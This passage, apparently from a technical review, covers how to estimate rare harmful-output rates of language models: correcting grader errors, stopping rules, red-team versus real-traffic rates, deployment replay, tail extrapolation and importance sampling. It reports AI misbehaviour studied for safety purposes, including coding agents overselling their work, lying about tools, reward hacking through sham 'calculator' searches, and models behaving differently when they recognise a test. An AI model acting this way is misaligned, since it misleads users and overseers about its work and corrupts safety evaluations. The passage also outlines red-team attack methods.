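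It is far better to have people read all 1,090 flagged outputs, which removes the false positives and leaves 90 confirmed as harmful. Dividing 90 by the detection rate of 0.9 gives 100 harmful outputs in the million, or 1 in 10,000, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000 after allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate. This works only if the 100 harmful outputs used to measure the detection rate resemble those in the test. Known harmful outputs may be easier to spot, which would make the corrected rate too low.

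### Reusing a grader's error rates

A grader's mistakes depend on the outputs it grades, so a correction measured once may not suit every new model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which two graders often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. They also show that a grader with 80% accuracy on each of two systems can produce measured attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, even when the true rate is 50% for both.

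In the example with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, suppose a new model has the same harm rate, but its longer refusals raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Correcting with the old false-positive rate would give an estimated harm rate of 12 in 10,000. If the false-positive rate instead fell to 0.05%, the same correction would give a negative estimate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that one grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Sharing one correction between two models can reverse their comparison, and in the biology data it gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model, which loses part of the saving from sharing a correction.

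False positives also accumulate when a red team tries each request many times and counts it as a failure if any output is marked harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a model that never produces harm would still appear to fail on about 9.5% of requests after 100 tries each, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. The team should check by hand the outputs marked harmful before publishing such a rate.

### The same calculation in neuroscience

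Neuroscientists face the grader problem when they ask how many people show an effect, such as a brain response to a sound. They run a statistical test on each participant, and some participants will test positive by chance. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince et al., 2021) estimates the prevalence, or the share of the population with a true positive result, while allowing for those false positives.

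If the test's false-positive rate is α and the prevalence is γ, the probability that a random participant tests positive is

θ = α + (1 − α)γ

This is the flag-rate equation with α in place of FPR, γ in place of h, and a TPR of 1. With a uniform prior and k positives among n participants, the posterior for θ is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), cut off below α because the positive rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate. Converting each value of θ to γ = (θ − α)/(1 − α) gives a posterior for the prevalence. In one example, 24 of 30 participants test positive and α is 5%. The most probable prevalence is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.79, and the 96% credible interval runs from 0.61 to 0.91.

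The same method works for AI outputs, with outputs in place of participants, flags in place of positive tests, and the posterior also cut off at TPR. For the 1,090 flags in a million outputs, with known error rates, the credible interval is again about 0.3 to 1.7 in 10,000. Unlike the simple correction, the cut-off prevents a negative harm rate when the grader happens to raise fewer flags than expected.

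A neuroscientist sets the false-positive rate by choosing a significance threshold, but a developer has to measure it. In a Bayesian analysis, the developer can give TPR and FPR their own posteriors from the human-labelled outputs, draw values from each, and convert θ to a harm rate for each draw. Ince et al. also deliberately leave missed effects out of the estimate, so their prevalence is a conservative lower bound on how many people truly have the effect. A lower bound on a harm rate is optimistic, so a developer can't set TPR to 1 as they do.

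A bootstrap can correct for clustering and grader error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resampled 82 whole papers, so that pairs from the same paper stayed together, and drew new values for the grader's detection and false-positive rates before correcting for the grader's errors. A developer could resample whole prompts in the same way, provided the grader had flagged some outputs, since the bootstrap fails on a sample of zeros.

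### Stopping when something turns up

A red-teamer who has found a working attack has little reason to keep testing in the same way. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, and testers stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts. Their reports would average about 4.7%, mainly because a few lucky testers succeed almost immediately and report very high rates. Testers could largely solve this problem by deciding in advance to stop at the tenth success. If that takes N attempts, the estimate 9/(N − 1) is correct on average.

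A developer hoping for a reassuring result has the opposite incentive, to keep testing after a bad one. Suppose it wants a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. It tests about 1,000 outputs and stops if none is harmful. If one is, it extends the test to about 1,600 outputs, which is enough to meet the target if it finds no more harmful outputs. It extends the test to 2,100 if it finds a second and to 2,600 if it finds a third. A model with a harm rate just above 0.3% should pass no more than 5% of the time, but with these extensions it passes about 11% of the time.

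A Bayesian posterior is less sensitive to the stopping rule. One harmful output in 500 attempts gives the same posterior whether the tester planned 500 attempts or stopped at the first harmful output, as long as the decision to stop depended only on results in the data. But the posterior is still only as good as the prior, and it does not guarantee that a model with a harm rate above 0.3% will fail the test 95% of the time. A regulator that wants such a guarantee has to know the stopping rule.

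Stopping early can also save a lot of money. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine settings and led to the same overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously as measured performance approaches zero. Rare harms need this safeguard because a short run of harmless outputs can easily look like a stable estimate.

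### Rules that allow repeated looks

Testers who want to watch the results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. They can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and still rely on the latest interval.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes, with less for each later one. After n tests the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

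√[ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)],  with δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

The guarantee is sound, but the interval is far too wide for rare harms. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 9.5%, and lowering it to 0.3% would take about 1.8 million clean tests. The formula allows for as much chance variation as a rate near 50% would produce, so the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tests. The exact bound when every test is clean shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

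A few planned looks raise the upper bound much less. The developer could decide in advance to check the results after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 outputs, and allow each check a quarter of the 5% error. If the first check found no harmful outputs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound would then be 0.44%, calculated at the 98.75% level, instead of 0.30%.

If the 1,000 clean outputs at the first check came from 100 prompts with a ρ of 0.5, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, these corrections together raise the upper bound to about 2.7%, nine times the figure from the rule of three.

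### Changing course

Confidence sequences let testers choose when to stop, but they don't let testers change what they are measuring along the way. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which applies them to game-playing agents, assumes a fixed agent facing a fixed opponent. That assumption fails if the red-teamer learns from each attempt or the developer patches the model halfway through.

Suppose a red team makes ten attempts on each of 50 topics. Attempts succeed 10% of the time on one topic and never on the others, so the average success rate across topics is 0.2%. The first 500 attempts will produce one harmful output on average. If the team then spends another 500 attempts on the topic where it found harm, it will get about 50 more. The combined rate is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%, which is about 25 times the average across topics and about half the rate on the vulnerable topic. With a different split between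 searching and following up, the combined rate for the same model could be almost anywhere between 0.2% and 10%.

The remedy is to keep the initial and follow-up attempts separate. Before starting, the team fixes the topics, the number of attempts on each and the rule for stopping, and it estimates the average rate from those attempts alone. Follow-up attempts have their own denominator and describe only the weakness they explore. The team should also log failed attempts, because recording only the promising ones leaves both denominators unknown.

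Many red teams do not need to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, showing that a model can behave in a certain harmful way. A team with that goal should be free to follow every lead, and its report can describe the failures it found without turning them into a percentage.

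## Does a red-team rate say how often users will meet the harm?

Correcting for clusters, grader errors and early stopping gives a better estimate of how often a red team's prompts cause harm. It still doesn't show how often users will meet that harm, because red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause it. The glioma researchers studied patients who came to one hospital for surgery, so their sample resembled the patients the hospital would treat next, except that it left out those who missed the follow-up. Red-teaming is more like a study that recruits only patients whose doctors expect them to get worse.

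A clean result has the same weakness, since it puts no limit on how often harm could occur in uses that the test hardly covers. In Kaur's extreme case, those uses make up nearly all real traffic, so the test could come back clean even if almost every real use ended in harm. A developer therefore can't use a test result to put any limit on the rate of harm users will meet without assuming something about how the test prompts relate to real traffic.

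Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

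### Adding up the kinds of use

The overall harm rate can be calculated from kinds of use instead of single prompts, by multiplying each kind's share of traffic by its harm rate and adding the results. A red team can estimate the harm rate for one kind of use, deliberate attacks, but not the share of traffic those attacks make up. In the invented example below, the developer knows everything except how common skilled attacks will be.

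| Kind of use | Share of traffic | Harm rate within it | Harmful outputs per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | about 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Skilled attacks | between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.2 to 20 |
| All uses | 100% | | 1.3 to 21 |

Suppose the 20% comes from 100 successes in 500 independent attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 24%. If the developer knew that 1 in 100,000 uses was a skilled attack, those attacks would add 1.7 to 2.4 harmful outputs per million uses. Uncertainty about that share widens the range to 0.2 to 20 per million.

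The share and the success rate multiply, so their uncertainties add on a log scale. If we read the hundredfold range for the share as a 95% interval, the share accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the attacks' contribution. A better count of how often attacks occur would therefore narrow the forecast a great deal, while thousands of extra red-team attempts would barely change it. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are as skilled as the red team.

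Rates can differ widely even between two samples of real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) measured how often coding agents severely "oversell" their work by making misleading claims about how well it went. This happened in 1.8% of about 4,800 sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of about 3,600 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The two groups had different users and tasks, and probably a different mix of models, so neither rate is a safe estimate for a third group.

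Developers sometimes acknowledge the mismatch. OpenAI published results from its usual conversational tests for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, but said it did not believe they reflected the model's real-world risk.

### No fixed conversion factor

A developer might hope to learn from past releases how to convert a test rate into the rate in real use. Williams and colleagues had the data to try this. OpenAI's safety reports include a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Like red-team prompts, these were selected because they tend to produce failures. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on this test with its rates in ChatGPT traffic after release.

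| Kind of output | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Harmful replies per 100,000 in real traffic | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Violence had a much higher failure rate than sexual content on the test, but sexual content was eight times as common in real traffic. The extremism test found no failures, although real users did get extremist outputs.

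The ratio isn't stable within a category either. GPT-5 produced hateful content on 11.7% of the relevant test prompts and in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. GPT-5.2's test rate was much lower, at 2.1%, but its real rate was higher, at 17.8 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues nevertheless fitted a separate conversion formula for each category, using the three releases before GPT-5.4. For nonviolent crimes, the formula predicted 0.7 harmful replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 11.4. Errors of this size are not surprising, because each formula had two parameters and was fitted to only three data points.

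### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, avoids the conversion by having the new model write replies in a random sample of real conversations. A grader model, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

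Using the same grader at both stages makes the comparison fair, but the study mostly tests whether replay predicts what the grader will flag. Harm the grader misses at both stages would not show up as a forecasting error.

The 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and the team removed identifying details before using them. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's deployment and provided the outcomes for the main test. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.2, of which it had about 200,000. The forecasts covered 20 categories, eleven for disallowed or sensitive content and nine for behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about tools.

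The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. This timing protects the revised forecasts against tuning to the results, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Which comparisons the simulation won

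The most favourable result concerns the direction of change. Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

That gap is partly due to the scoring. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Including the cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

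The simulation also did well at telling common failures from rare ones. Over 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

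The researchers had planned to test the simulation against that simple forecaster. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave the real count, as the glioma researchers did with their predictive distributions, and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that replaying the conversations worked better than assuming nothing would change.

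A few common failures strongly influenced that average. GPT-5.4 made up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation had predicted 127 and GPT-5.2's rate was 268. Leaving out this category would have put the simulation ahead. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, predicting 198 per 100,000 when the real rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's was only 65. Because the result depended so much on two or three categories, the test could not show much either way.

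The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where a forecast of no change was already fairly accurate. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't choose the better method for each category.

The simulation also had a bias that carried over from one model to the next, which helps explain why it predicted directions better than levels. It estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0, and at 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change would have given a much closer forecast for GPT-5.4, about 54. But across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this adjustment would have cut the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

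The result of the formal comparison with Challenging Prompts depends on the version of the forecasts. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts from before the release and 0.006 for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, the team found mistakes in its analysis, and correcting them raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmation.

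### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, where its estimate was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI classes these sham searches as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2. Predicting no change would have been closer, off by a factor of about three. Chance can't explain a gap this wide between the forecast and the actual rate, even though the forecast rested on only about three cases in the replayed conversations.

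To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. This lets them split the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / real rate)

The first factor measures the forecast error caused by changes in users' conversations between the two models. The second measures simulation fidelity, because the model and the conversations are the same as in reality and any difference comes from how the replay ran. The two can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

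Most of the large errors came from the simulation's imperfect fidelity. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the replay itself therefore accounts for at least an eightfold error. The team suspects the main cause was sampling replies through different software from that used to serve real users, and says it has since fixed this.

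This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the error from changed traffic was small for two similar models in the same product, released a few months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract different uses. Misbehaviour rates also changed over time within a single deployment, typically by more than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that.

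Agent sessions are harder to replay faithfully because an agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

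### Forecasts without private data

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside evaluators can't replay them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic in 19 categories.

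In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. So if the forecast from WildChat is 10 harmful replies per 100,000, the real figure could easily be anywhere from 1 to 100. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to predict the number of incidents precisely. The mean error was smaller, at 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent traffic for the three models in the main study.

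The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight kinds of misalignment, because six categories that far off would push the average higher. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. Some gap is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few resemble an agent's work.

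Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a grader who can't see a model's doubts can't easily tell that the model hid them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had Petri results, the two rankings almost matched. Petri is an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to reveal severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings are similar because ordinary chats contain information about severe risks or because common, milder failures determine much of the Petri score.

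### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay over red-teaming is that the conversations look real, which makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test (an ability called evaluation awareness). Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

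Statements about being tested are much less common when the model isn't asked. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was probably in a safety test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in replayed traffic. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' study suggested that broken tools and other surprises prompt such statements, and that a simulation without realistic tools contains fewer of these surprises. If so, the replay may be least realistic in some of the situations where models are most likely to misbehave.

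A model's ability to recognize a test matters for a harm forecast only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

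Other experiments found the opposite bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour became more common when a model's reasoning about being tested was removed from its output.

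Because the effect of evaluation awareness differs between models and between tests, and can even change direction, a developer can't apply a standard correction and would have to measure the effect for each new model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 for including little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Readers have to guess what the model would have done in those transcripts if it had believed the situation was real.

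Much of this research also relies on reading a model's reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview, urges policymakers to make sure this reasoning stays readable to humans and to strengthen safeguards after release, when test results matter less.

### Attackers and very rare failures

Old conversations contain attacks that people designed for the old model. After a release, attackers look for new ones, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a harmful answer is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 new versions of harmful requests. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude without changing the meaning of the request.

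A successful attack can also spread. Suppose that 1 use in a million in the old traffic is a skilled attack, and that replaying those attacks on the new model works 1% of the time. The forecast from attacks is then 0.01 harmful outputs per million uses. If someone publishes a prompt that works half the time and attacks rise to 1 use in 100,000, the real figure is 5 per million, or 500 times the forecast. Neither the rise in attacks nor the rise in their success rate was visible in the old conversations.

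OpenAI's sample may underrepresent attackers in particular. It includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model have good reasons to refuse, or to use temporary chats or the API, which the sample excludes.

Any method that counts cases has trouble with very rare failures. The team also checked GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misalignment and found none. With about 700,000 conversations, it could claim to rule out new kinds only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000, and only if it assumed that its audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A failure just below that limit would still happen more than 25,000 times in a billion replies. For severe harms that are far rarer, a developer has to extrapolate or look for them deliberately.

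### What red-teaming is still good for

The main strength of red-teaming is that it deliberately looks for failures. A red team can send a thousand requests for help with a weapon in a day, whereas a thousand ordinary conversations may not include one. OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to red-teaming and keeps targeted tests for rare but severe harms.

A successful attack is strong evidence about what a model can do. Kaur calculates that a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model has the dangerous ability by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the testing procedure would produce a false finding. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold, however rare the harm is among users. Someone still has to check that the output is dangerous, which practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found difficult because a model may answer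 a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that pose no real risk.

A failed attack can also be informative if the red team knows how often it breaks safe and unsafe models. Suppose a skilled team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A full campaign that fails then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptably safe by nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence when testing for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 against half that rate. If the team breaks 85% of acceptably safe models instead of 10%, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

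The team can measure its success rate on unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that almost no developer reports this rate. The rate on safe models is harder to establish. If the new model behaves better because it recognises the test, both rates will make the failed campaign look more reassuring than it should.

Red-team prompts also help show whether a particular weakness has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real traffic and from human red-teamers. Developers can use the remaining failures to decide what to fix. The result supports the claim that Astra is safer on those requests, but it is weaker evidence that users will meet less harm, given how often Challenging Prompts got the direction of change wrong for earlier releases.

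A red team contributes most to a forecast by measuring the harm rate within each kind of attack. The developer can use the previous model's logs to estimate what share of traffic each kind makes up, give that estimate a wide range before release, and update it as real traffic arrives.

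## Can rates too low to observe be estimated?

A developer needs about 3 million tests with no harmful output to show by counting that a harm occurs in fewer than one use in a million. Counting requires so many tests because it uses only one fact about each output, whether the grader called it harmful. A prompt that drew ten refusals could have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. The developer can often learn more, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, even if the model has never produced it.

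Researchers have tried three ways to estimate rates too low to measure by counting. In extrapolation, they measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to elicit a harmful output, then predict the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts. In importance sampling, they draw outputs from an altered model in which harm is common, then correct for the alteration. The third method is to search for harmful outputs to one prompt and add up their probabilities, which gives a proven minimum for that prompt's rate of harm.

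### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the most dangerous prompt in a deployment will be. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. It is −2.63 for a p of 1 in a million, −1.53 for 1%, and 4.60 for 99%.

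Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect that the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

log S(s) ≈ a·s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then want Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

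−log n = a·Q(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 6.6%. The line through these two points has a = −4.55 and b = −11.46. Extending it gives the last two rows of the table.

| One prompt in | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.51 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
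| 1,000 | 2.72 | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | −0.49 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.51 to the score. A developer whose worst test prompt worked about once in 15 tries should therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 such prompts to include one that works more than a third of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same pool. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues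 report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these misses would have mattered little in practice, because most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which was often far too low for anyone to encounter that sentence.

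A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The team sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term as harmful. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test prompt produced harmful outputs more than half the time but a prompt in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range with their forecasts and identify this as future work. In the worked example, even if the line were exactly right, the elicitation probability of the worst of 100,000 prompts would vary by chance, with a 95% range of about 27% to 64%. The line is also uncertain because it depends on only ten points, which leaves a standard error of at least about a third on the rate at which scores rise. That error alone would spread the 37% over a range from roughly 15% to 60%. A full predictive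 distribution would include both sources of uncertainty and be wider than either range.

### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically which way these forecasts err. The chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%, so even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be below the real maximum that often. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were below the maximum in only 34% of trials, which suggests that they tend to be too high.

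Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method itself tends to overpredict, partly because chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to flatten the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches higher scores when extended. The bias grows as the line is extended further. If the true value for 100,000 prompts in the worked example is 37%, their figures imply that the average forecast score from 1,000 prompts would correspond to about 54%.

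For a safety forecast, that is the better direction in which to be wrong. The forecast becomes too low when the deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose such prompts make up a share ε of the population, the test has m prompts and the deployment has N. The probability that the test misses them all and the deployment does not is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

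If ε is 1 in 10,000, the test has 1,000 prompts and the deployment has 100,000, this comes to 90%. The deployment would typically contain ten of these prompts, but the line would describe only the milder prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small model instructed to keep a password secret. Nearly all the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, and a few were attacks optimized by computer against the model. In one illustration, the line predicted that the worst prompt would extract the password 35% of the time, but the actual figure was 93%.

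In a test on real WildChat conversations, which extrapolated from 5,000 to 50,000, forecasts of a toxicity score were too high by about three times the built-in bias. Forecasts for a measure of the text's improbability were too low. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction to every kind of harm.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until its failures follow a straighter line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold in one with 8 billion. The training included examples of the rare attacks, so the result doesn't show that the remedy would help with unforeseen attacks.

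The method assumes that the line continues beyond the tested prompts, which no test can verify. If 1,000 tested prompts include none of an unusual kind, the rule of three implies only that this kind makes up less than about 0.3% of the population. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, but attackers can break this assumption by adapting to the new model.

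### Sampling from a more harmful model

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and measuring a low one by repeated sampling is slow. Importance sampling speeds this up. The tester makes an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs often, draws k outputs x₁, …, xₖ from it, and gives each a weight that corrects for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ)

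Here P(x) is the probability of output x under the original model, A(x) is its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. An output that the alteration made 5,000 times more likely is weighted by 1/5,000.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration raised the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, that factor is 5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful, and dividing that fraction by 5,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

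Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows how precise such an estimate is. If r is the share of the altered model's outputs that are harmful, the variance, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of different harmful outputs. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so 500 samples give a standard error of 4.5% of the true value. Sampling the original model would take about 5 million outputs to do as well.

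Real alterations are uneven, and D can be enormous without the tester noticing. Suppose half of the harmful probability comes from direct answers and half from answers disguised as fiction. The altered model gives a direct harmful answer half the time but a fictional one only once in a million tries. In 1,999 of every 2,000 tests of 500 samples each, no fictional answer will appear. The estimate will then be about 1 in 20,000, half the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the remaining test, one fictional answer will carry a weight of 50 and push the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the far more common underestimates.

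Importance sampling therefore provides a standard error, but that error is reliable only if the altered model reaches every important route to harm. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the observed weights to check for routes that the samples missed.

### What the savings were

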